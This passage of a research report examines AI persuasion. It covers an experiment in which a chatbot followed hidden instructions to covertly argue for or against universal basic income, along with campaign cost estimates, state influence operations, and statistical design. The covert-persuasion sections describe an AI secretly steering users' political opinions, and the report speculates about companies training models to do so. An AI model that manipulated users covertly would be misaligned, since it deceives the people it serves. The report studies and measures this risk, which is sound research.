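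Natural openings were scarce. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of everyone's daily news digest and added suggested questions about the economy to the home page. They made these changes in all three groups, so the groups stayed comparable. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

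Participants answered three questions about UBI before and after the chat in the final survey. Their answers before the chat measured the covert effect, with both of the other groups as the comparison. Their answers after the chat measured the effect of the open chat.

| Outcome | Covert persuasion, eight weeks | Open persuasion, one chat |
|---|---|---|
| All three questions | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
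| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for a UBI of $1,500 a month, counted as yes or no | 1 pp | 21 pp |

The covert effect is about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate. Its plausible range is about zero to 0.07 SD. On the yes-or-no question, the range is −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't establish that eight weeks of covert argument would win any votes. For the open chat, the range is 17 to 25 points.

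The open chat makes the small covert result much more informative. Similar participants answered the same questions, and their answers shifted a lot after one conversation, so neither stubborn participants nor an insensitive scale can explain why the hidden arguments had so little effect.

### Separating exposure from acceptance

Many people in the covert group never received an argument about UBI, and they pull down the average. In Zaller's terms, a message has to be received before anyone can accept it. If the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never received an argument, then:

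effect of assignment = increase in the share who received the message × effect on those people

Assignment to the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing by that share gives the effect on people who got the message because of their assignment:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still about a fifth of the 0.36 SD from the open chat. Overall, the open chat was about ten times as effective as covert persuasion. A factor of two comes from people who never received the argument, and the remaining factor of five from its weaker effect on those who did.

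The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions changed attitudes only through conversations in which the chatbot clearly argued its side. In some other conversations, it mentioned UBI but hedged. If those also shifted attitudes in the assigned direction, the effect of a clear argument was smaller than 0.07 SD.

The calculation treats one argument in eight weeks the same as ten, so rarity could still matter in another way. People who received any arguments had fewer than three on average. To test whether more would have helped, Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of people for whom it was predicted to come up most averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that extra arguments don't help, because if every persuasive conversation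 had added the same small amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the study was too small to detect reliably.

The brevity of the arguments probably explains some of the gap. Sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open chat. The British studies linked persuasion to the number of factual claims an AI makes, and an AI can make very few in 54 words.

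But someone who had two or three covert conversations read perhaps 150 words about UBI in total. That is most of the amount supplied in the open chat, yet the effect was only a fifth as large. The way the arguments were presented may matter as well as the number of words. In the open chat, people were thinking about UBI, the arguments came one after another, and the AI could answer objections. In a covert conversation, someone who wanted help with a budget could skip the sentence about UBI.

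Timing also favoured the open chat, because participants rated UBI immediately after it, while people in the covert group might have last read an argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among the 24% of participants who had an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had one in the previous week. These groups depended on how participants used the chatbot, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one, but it is consistent with an effect that fades within days.

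Fading is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale after five weeks, so 57% of it remained. If the open UBI chat's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.2 SD, three times the covert effect on people who received an argument. The researchers had planned a survey four weeks later that could have checked this, but they cancelled it.

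Hidden persuasion had a larger effect when the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In a pilot before the main experiment, the same participants discussed social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had hidden instructions to stress the benefits for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. Attitudes in the two groups then differed by 0.17 SD. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

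### What a determined company could do

Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use. UBI is an unfamiliar issue with supporters in both parties, the kind of topic Hovland observed that experimenters tend to choose. The researchers also paid participants $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, and steered everyone towards economic topics. A company that wanted to influence opinion on abortion would have far fewer opportunities, because abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 1.8% for economic problems.

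Other features of the study probably reduced the effect. The instructions were deliberately restrained, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade or have it cite slanted sources. Participants had used the platform for only a month before the persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. They also answered a question about UBI in the weekly surveys, which may have made some of them stick to their earlier answers.

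A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instructions, the covert group was more likely than the control group to say that the platform was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion would be hard to hide and could drive customers away. The differences were small, though, at about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The covert group didn't detectably send fewer messages, although the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay. A company with few competitors might accept the risk of losing some customers.

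Such a company would also have an advantage over any campaign because it already has an audience. Suppose 20 million voters use a chatbot that covertly argues for one side of a ballot measure. If the estimate of 1 percentage point is right, 200,000 of them would change their vote, at almost no extra cost to the company. That could decide a close vote, even though the effect on each user is small. But the true figure could just as well be zero, and people's choice of candidate is harder to change than their opinion of UBI.

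### The cost of persuading one voter

A campaign has to buy attention before it can persuade anyone. Chen and colleagues combined the two steps into a single price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ probability that reaching them changes their view

In their tuition experiment, the chatbot and the video of a teacher each raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. To find the cost of reaching people, the researchers looked up the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. They also spent a few hundred dollars on Meta advertisements to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, and some of the advertisements offered a $1 reward. Their third source of cost data was Prolific's pool of survey participants.

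| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the effects in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain on YouTube, where viewers can look away. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1% for the video but assumed the chatbot would keep all of its effect, and they acknowledge this difference as a limitation.

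If both kept 14% of their effect, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot between $340 and $530. If the advertisement kept only 1%, it would cost $100 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would have to keep between 48% and 74% of its effect to match that, depending on how the campaign recruits people. The chatbot may lose less of its effect than the video, since someone who types a reply is paying some attention. But the people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific participants did, so it is too generous to assume that it loses none.

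*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a later study by some of the same researchers, found that newer chatbots outperformed campaign advertisements. A model that persuades twice as many of the people who talk to it halves the cost per persuaded voter, but it doesn't increase the number of people who start a conversation.

That number was low. The Meta advertisement with a reward reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They suspect that even these estimates are too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign. Yet on their assumptions, the chatbot advertisement wins about 4 votes for every 10,000 people who see it, nearly as many as the YouTube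 advertisement, which wins about 5.

People may also be put off by the idea of a campaign chatbot, an effect that a campaign would miss if it counted only the votes won in its chats. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 Americans and Britons to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact came from a human or an AI, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. Using an AI made no detectable difference to how willing people said they were to take part. But it made them more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns and worsened their opinion of the organisation, by about half a point on seven-point scales.

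### The missing effect in real elections

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 were using chatbots to text with voters, and that the systems could hold thousands of conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, one campaign said that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 100,000 texts would produce 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations.

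In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The difficulty of getting attention also limits good uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories. Tadepalli goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. He calls what happens in experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants are willing, listen to long arguments and trust the AI by default.

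The low reply rate supports Simon's point about attention, but the texts may still have been worth the money. The rate is about twice the share of people who started a proper conversation after seeing the Meta advertisement. If each text cost 3 cents, an invented figure, each reply would cost $1.76. With an effect of 5 percentage points per reply, that would come to $35 per persuaded voter, less than for any method in the table. The effect may be much smaller, since most people who replied soon stopped, and the reply rate doesn't measure it.

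Tadepalli's other evidence comes from election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans did about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument has no control group, so Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The failure of advertisements made with AI is also little evidence about the effects of conversations with it. A modest effect would not be visible in the results anyway. The 57,000 votes in Chen and colleagues' calculation would be less than 0.06% of an electorate of 100 million, and the polls were wrong by several points. The midterms are good evidence that chatbots don't move most voters by 21 points, but they are not good evidence against small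 effects on a few voters.

Tadepalli asks whether anyone has seen an anonymous bot account change a person's mind. Some bots could have done so unnoticed, because readers would not recognise the ones that passed as people. But someone could defend any claim about invisible influence this way, so the objection shouldn't count for much without other evidence. The eight-week experiment is much better evidence for Tadepalli's side than the question is, because it had a control group and could have detected an effect far smaller than the open chat's.

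The campaigns in the CBS News report were still experimenting, and NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found the texting industry divided over whether AI would transform its work or leave political texts as limited and annoying as before. Campaigns may learn to get more replies. Voters may also start more political conversations with AI themselves, which would remove the cost of reaching them. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

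Experiments can understate persuasion too, because researchers usually can't let an AI lie as freely as a propagandist would. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Accounts run by GPT-4o, some with invented identities such as a trauma counsellor, ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In OpenAI's own test, which asked paid raters to judge written arguments, the same model reached about the 78th. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the lying helped. The forum is also a rare place where people ask to be persuaded, so the AI didn't have to win their attention first. Linch gives more weight to other settings, where the signs of AI influence are weak, and places current AI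 somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader.

A campaign could measure both exposure and persuasion with the texts it already sends. It could send everyone the same neutral opening message, then randomly assign those who reply to a persuasive chat or one about an unrelated topic. The reply rate would measure exposure, and a later survey of both groups would measure the persuasive chat's effect on people who had not been paid to have it. This would be much more efficient than comparing everyone the campaign texted with a random group it left alone, because so few people reply.

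## What researchers of influence operations add

Most persuasion experiments measure whether people adopt the AI's view, but covert propagandists often want something else. During the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Investigators generally agree that the agency wanted to win votes for Donald Trump, to get disaffected liberals to stay at home or vote for a third party, and to divide Americans more deeply (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*). It could have achieved the last two aims without changing anyone's opinion of Trump.

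Other operations try to silence critics or to look popular. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports on a campaign with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its tactics included filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts and forging documents. Another operation defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. It published articles about the case and commented on them from fake accounts, so it was mostly interacting with its own content. OpenAI concluded that the operators were trying to create the appearance of engagement.

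Contractors do much of this work. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT to help plan covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. Clients can't easily check whether a contractor has changed anyone's mind, but they can count posts. In the Argentine operation, one worker had instructions to publish 20 posts a day from each fake account and submit daily progress reports. Quotas like these reward volume whether or not anyone reads the posts.

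### Output, reach, engagement and effect

Output is what an operation publishes, and reach is the number of people who see it. Engagement is what people visibly do in response, such as liking or sharing a post. Effect is the change the operation causes in what people believe or do. Any of the first three can be large while the next is close to zero.

The Rybar-linked user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The top tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, but only about four times as many per follower. An experiment that paid people to read all six might find them equally persuasive, and it would miss the main reason one mattered more than another,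 which was the number of followers each account had.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of an operation's influence. In the 2016 Russian campaign, 1% of the accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts that Eady and colleagues found in people's feeds. Engagement is a little more informative, but operators can fake it with their own accounts, and real people sometimes share a post to mock it.

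Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed AI-assisted campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the company Graphika, which investigates online networks. AI had made the campaigns faster and larger, but most of the content was poor and few real users engaged with it. Some operators left their AI prompts in published headlines. Others tried to disguise articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN but left its logo on the pictures. However, investigators can study only the operations they catch, and careless ones are easier to catch, so the average covert campaign may be better than these.

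### The Breakout Scale

Investigators rarely have surveys of the people a campaign reached, so they look for signs that its messages are spreading. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated such campaigns for Graphika and OpenAI, says in the University of Michigan's *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns* that he asks where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. His Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, uses the answers to sort operations into six categories. The examples in the table follow an invented rumour that a city's traffic charge will pay for councillors' holidays.

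| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The story stays in one community on one platform | Members of one drivers' group on Facebook discuss it |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond one community | Parents' and cyclists' groups on Facebook pick it up |
| 3 | It spreads between communities on several platforms | It also takes off on X and TikTok |
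| 4 | Mainstream media report it uncritically | The city's newspaper prints it as fact |
| 5 | A celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | A famous footballer repeats it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The council suspends the charge |

An investigator starts an operation in the lowest category and moves it up when there is evidence that it fits the next one. The categories are ranked but not evenly spaced, so Category 4 doesn't mean twice the impact of Category 2. They also don't measure audience size, and a few careless editors can be enough to raise a rating. Posts on the Argentine operation's Facebook pages typically got fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites had published some of its articles.

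Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 rated 4 and 5, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. The first, from Iran, invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though the articles often drew little reaction. In the second, a Russian group apparently controlled a think tank in Latin America whose local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for. During protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which suggests that officials thought the rumour was spreading but doesn't show how many people believed it.

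The scale can also underrate an operation that doesn't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) gives the example of a service that used Anthropic's Claude to run fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic said that such operations, which build relationships and join communities, need other measures. On the scale, a chatbot that privately befriended 20 city councillors would stay in Category 1 until the councillors acted on its advice.

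### Real propaganda against GPT-3

Investigators can also give experimenters real propaganda as a benchmark. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence or two stating each article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each topic.

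In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated their agreement with the main claims on four of the six topics without reading anything about them. Those answers served as the control. Each person then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated the main claims on those two. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| What people had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
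| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, leaving out two that didn't make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

The last figure probably overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was. The researchers picked the best articles by their scores in the same survey, so some of those articles scored highest by chance. If 400 people read each article, its score would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the top scorer of three equally good articles would look about 2 points better than it was. That could explain a good part of the 5.3-point lead over the original propaganda. A propagandist without survey data would also have to guess which article was best.

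The 23-point effect of the original propaganda is much larger than most effects on political attitudes, but participants were judging matters of fact, such as whether Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. Many had probably never heard this claim before, and they answered soon after reading an article that asserted it. The experiment shows that people will accept an unfamiliar claim from an article, but not that they came to think differently about American foreign policy or would have clicked on the article at home.

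GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than real propaganda, but that result doesn't measure how persuasive current models are. Goldstein and colleagues expected its successors to do at least as well, and newer models have since out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers. Those contests used conversations, so they don't replace the comparison with real propaganda articles, which researchers could repeat with a current model.

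### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation as it adopted AI. DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. From 20 September they reworded the articles, and one published that day included a note that GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

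After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as the baseline, which avoids exaggerating the change. But the researchers had no similar site that didn't use AI to compare it with, and the operators may have gained staff or money at the same time. The operators also changed their sources, from mostly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT to Fox News and various Russian state media.

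Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate the share p of each article devoted to each of 28 topics, then calculated:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

An article about a single topic scores 0, and one that mixes several scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this average measures how much each article mixes topics, not how many topics the site covers. A site with one article purely about guns and another purely about Ukraine would average 0. The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range, since AI let the operators translate Russian articles and rewrite mainstream ones with the slant they wanted.

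To test quality, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 Americans. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. People found the site about equally credible in both periods. Ten articles per period is a small sample, so a modest loss of persuasiveness is still possible.

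Most of these articles may not have needed to persuade anyone, because they mainly helped the site look genuine. The operation used the site to make invented stories look like the work of a real news outlet. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. To measure what AI added, an experiment could show everyone the yacht story and randomly vary whether it appeared on a nearly empty site or among hundreds of plausible AI-written articles.

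### Who saw the Russian posts in 2016

Wack and colleagues measured the site's output and its articles' effect on paid readers, but not how many people visited it. Eady and colleagues had much better data on reach. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts of every account those people followed, so they could identify which posts came from the Internet Research Agency, directly or through retweets. The averages in the table are calculated from the study's totals.

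| Twitter users surveyed | Number of people | Share of all exposures | Average exposures per person, over about eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 15 | 70% | about 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | about 1,400 |
| Other 90% | 1,346 | 2% | about 10 |

These are potential exposures, since nobody knows which posts people read. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people who already favoured Trump. In the final month, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

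Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more between April and the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and people's opinions on the issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The estimated change in voting for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from −1.15 to 0.78.

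This makes it unlikely that the tweets alone decided the election. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so even a 0.78-point shift among them would equal a shift of about 0.16 points among all adults. If all of those people switched from Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would change by about 0.33 points. Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states that decided the election, by 0.77 points. The calculation assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin resembled those elsewhere and voted at the same rate as other adults.

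The upper bounds on attitude change are looser. For 17 of the 18 measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD. That threshold is nearly six times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument in the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, so they could have missed a small effect.

A correlation of zero can also hide an effect, because nobody assigned the posts at random. Suppose the most exposed people's ratings of Trump would have fallen by 2 points over the summer, but the Russian posts prevented the drop. If other people's ratings also stayed the same, the study would find no correlation despite the posts' 2-point effect. Counting posts that people scrolled past adds noise, which tends to push the estimated relationship towards zero.

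The result also doesn't cover Facebook or the hacking and leaking of emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in elections. People who never had a Russian tweet in their feeds could read about the interference in the news, so comparing people by exposure to the tweets would miss that effect.

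### Making an experiment more like a real campaign

To test whether a covert operation could weaken support for the traffic charge, researchers could show 2,000 residents a local news story with comments underneath. Everyone sees ten comments for the charge and ten against. Half also see 20 AI-written comments against it that appear to come from different people, so 75% of the comments they see about the charge are against it. The other half, the control group, see 20 extra comments on an unrelated subject.

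The researchers should still ask people to rate the charge, but also ask how many of their neighbours support it, how they feel about people on the other side, and whether they want to speak at a public meeting. If supporters' ratings stay at 80 but the share who volunteer to speak falls from 10% to 5%, the operation has discouraged half the potential speakers without converting anyone.

The wording of the comments matters too. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same message, and the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly. AI can make the repetition harder to notice by rewording each comment. To measure the effect of rewording, the researchers could show one group 20 copies of a single comment and another group 20 paraphrases of it. A third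 group could see comments from a real campaign, as a benchmark like the one Goldstein and colleagues used.

The apparent source of a message should also be realistic. By election day in 2016, 75–80% of exposures to foreign influence accounts came through retweets, often by ordinary people the user followed. A message from a friend may be more convincing than the same words from a stranger. Researchers could therefore randomly vary whether a post seems to come from an unknown account, a local news site or someone the participant knows.

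Operators often join existing arguments. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Researchers should likewise choose issues people are already arguing about, and recruit committed supporters and opponents. They could also recruit editors, who decide whether a planted article gets into a newspaper. With the editors' consent, researchers could send them both genuine and AI-written pitches over several months and count how many of each they would accept.

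To estimate a campaign's total effect, researchers would have to combine such results with data on who sees the posts and how many each person sees. If most of the persuasion comes from the first few posts a person sees, showing ten posts to each of 3,000 people could have far more effect than showing 30,000 posts to one enthusiast. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to see one, ten or a hundred posts over several weeks.

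## Setting the sample size, registering the plan and replicating

An argument slipped into an ordinary chat may shift people's views by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect that small takes far more people than most persuasion studies recruit. A study with too few people can miss a real effect or report it at several times its true size.

### How many people a study needs

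For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, so if the chatbot has no effect, the study has a 5% chance of reporting one, positive or negative. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study will miss a real effect of size d one time in five. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

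| Effect to detect | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One open chat about universal basic income (UBI) | about 120 |
| 0.24 SD | The invented traffic-charge chat | about 270 |
| 0.10 SD | A traffic-charge chat that adds only 2.5 points | about 1,570 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert argument about UBI | about 13,600 |

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by adjusting for covariates, background measures such as people's earlier answers. If the ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, the required sample falls from 13,600 people per group to about 4,900. Researchers then divide that number by the share of participants they expect to finish, which gives the number to recruit.

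In the eight-week chatbot experiment, 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the other two groups combined finished the final survey. Without covariates, the standard error would have been roughly √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) = 0.040 SD. Velez and colleagues reduced it to 0.018 SD by adjusting for up to six earlier UBI ratings per person and measures of trust and platform use. Without that adjustment, they would have needed nearly five times as many people to reach the same standard error.

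A study can reliably detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.05 SD. The observed effect was 0.034 SD. If that is the true effect, an identical experiment would find a significant result on a two-sided test slightly less than half the time. Raising the power to 80% would require starting with about 6,900 people so that about 5,600 completed the final survey. At the same response rate, the researchers would have had to email almost 11 million voters, and the three states' files held only 12.1 million usable addresses.

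The yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment gave an even less precise estimate. Its standard error was 1.36 percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 3.8 points or more, which would be very large in most elections. But the sample was easily large enough for the experiment's main comparison, in which the open chat beat covert persuasion by 0.31 SD, about nine times the standard error of that difference.

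Taking d from a pilot study is risky. Before launch, Velez and colleagues tested open UBI chats on 1,000 people from Prolific and found effects of 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who planned the later open chat around 0.56 SD would have recruited 50 people per group, which would have given only 44% power to detect the chat's actual effect of 0.36 SD. A better starting point is the smallest effect that would change a decision, such as the shift that could swing a close vote on the traffic charge.

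### Why small studies exaggerate

If ratings have an SD of 25 and researchers put 200 people in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is 2.5 points, so an estimate has to reach 4.9 points to be significant. If the traffic-charge chat's true effect is an increase of 2.5 points, any significant increase will be at least about twice the true effect.

If a hundred teams ran this study, about 17 would find a significant increase, and their estimates would average 6.2 points. If only those teams published, readers would think the chatbot was two and a half times as persuasive as it is. Publishing the other 83 estimates as well would correct the error, because the average of all hundred should be close to 2.5 points. Selecting significant results causes the exaggeration, which is worst when power is low. With 1,570 people per group, most estimates would be significant, so the published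 average would be only slightly too high.

For the same reason, the best of 20 prompts tested on small samples will look more effective than it is, as the best GPT-3 propaganda articles probably did. Researchers can avoid this by retesting the best prompt on new people and reporting only the second result.

### Subgroups and rankings need more people

Suppose researchers want to know whether the chat works better on drivers than on non-drivers, and each group makes up half the sample. Each group's estimate is noisier than the estimate from the whole sample, and the difference between the two contains error from both. The standard error of that difference is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

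In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.38, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 38% of the time if trust made no difference). Velez and colleagues had registered 17 subgroups and corrected for the number of tests, because 17 independent tests would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false positive if there were no real differences.

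Ranking AI models raises the same difficulty. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. The second, in November 2025, compared four models on the minimum wage and on college tuition for undocumented immigrants. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7.

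Each estimate had a standard error of 1.4 points, so the standard error of the gap between two models is up to √(1.4² + 1.4²) = 2.0 points. Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is clear, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, reliably detecting a 2-point gap without adjusting for covariates would take 15.7 × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800 people per model, compared with about 1,200 in the experiment.

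The four models ranked in the same order on immigration, which would happen only one time in 24 if they were equally persuasive. This is evidence that at least two of them differ in persuasiveness, most likely the first and the last, but it doesn't establish which model is second.

### Writing the plan down first

A preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses and planned analyses, made before researchers see the outcomes. Without one, they have many ways to find an effect by accident. Suppose the traffic-charge team has four questions to choose from. It can analyze everyone, only drivers or only non-drivers, and can keep or drop people who typed very little. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible results. If the AI had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 71%. The real results would overlap, which lowers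 the chance, but it would still be far above 5%.

The plan should give the exact wording of the main outcome and explain how the researchers will combine answers if it uses several questions. It should also list the subgroups and say who will be excluded, preferably based only on information from before assignment. Velez and colleagues, for example, limited the experiment to active users. Before a computer assigned anyone to a group, they also dropped 36 people who didn't fit into a complete randomisation block.

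Researchers also have to say whether a test is one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided test looks for an effect in only one direction and needs about a fifth fewer people, so researchers may be tempted to choose one after seeing a borderline result. The covert UBI effect had a one-sided p-value of 0.025, well below the 0.05 limit, but a two-sided test would have doubled it to 0.05. The researchers could justify the one-sided test because they had registered it, but the result is still borderline.

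The plan for a study of AI persuasion also has to specify the AI's full instructions, the exact model version, any settings such as whether the model reasons before it answers, and a rule for conversations in which the model refuses to argue. Researchers can revise their prompts freely before the experiment, but have to keep them fixed once it starts. In the eight-week study, the AI following the first draft of the hidden instructions brought up UBI in 8 of 40 test conversations when it was for UBI and in 2 of 40 when it was against it. The researchers rewrote the instructions to narrow that gap and left them unchanged once treatment began.

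### Six changes to one plan

Velez and colleagues registered their plan on 6 August 2026, a day after the covert persuasion started but before they had collected any outcomes. They later declared six departures from it.

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Added an economics story and suggested questions to everyone's home page | The groups stayed comparable, but the covert group received more arguments than ordinary use would have produced |
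| Decided afterwards how to turn ratings into a yes-or-no vote | Affects the headline figures of 1 and 21 percentage points |
| Simplified the method for predicting who would discuss UBI, and checked it late | Little, because the check did not use people's opinions |
| Used both untreated groups as the comparison in weekly surveys | None, because the paper reports the registered comparison too |
| Corrected the questions about the platform for multiple testing | Made it harder to find significant differences |
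| Cancelled the second final survey | Nobody knows how long either effect lasted |

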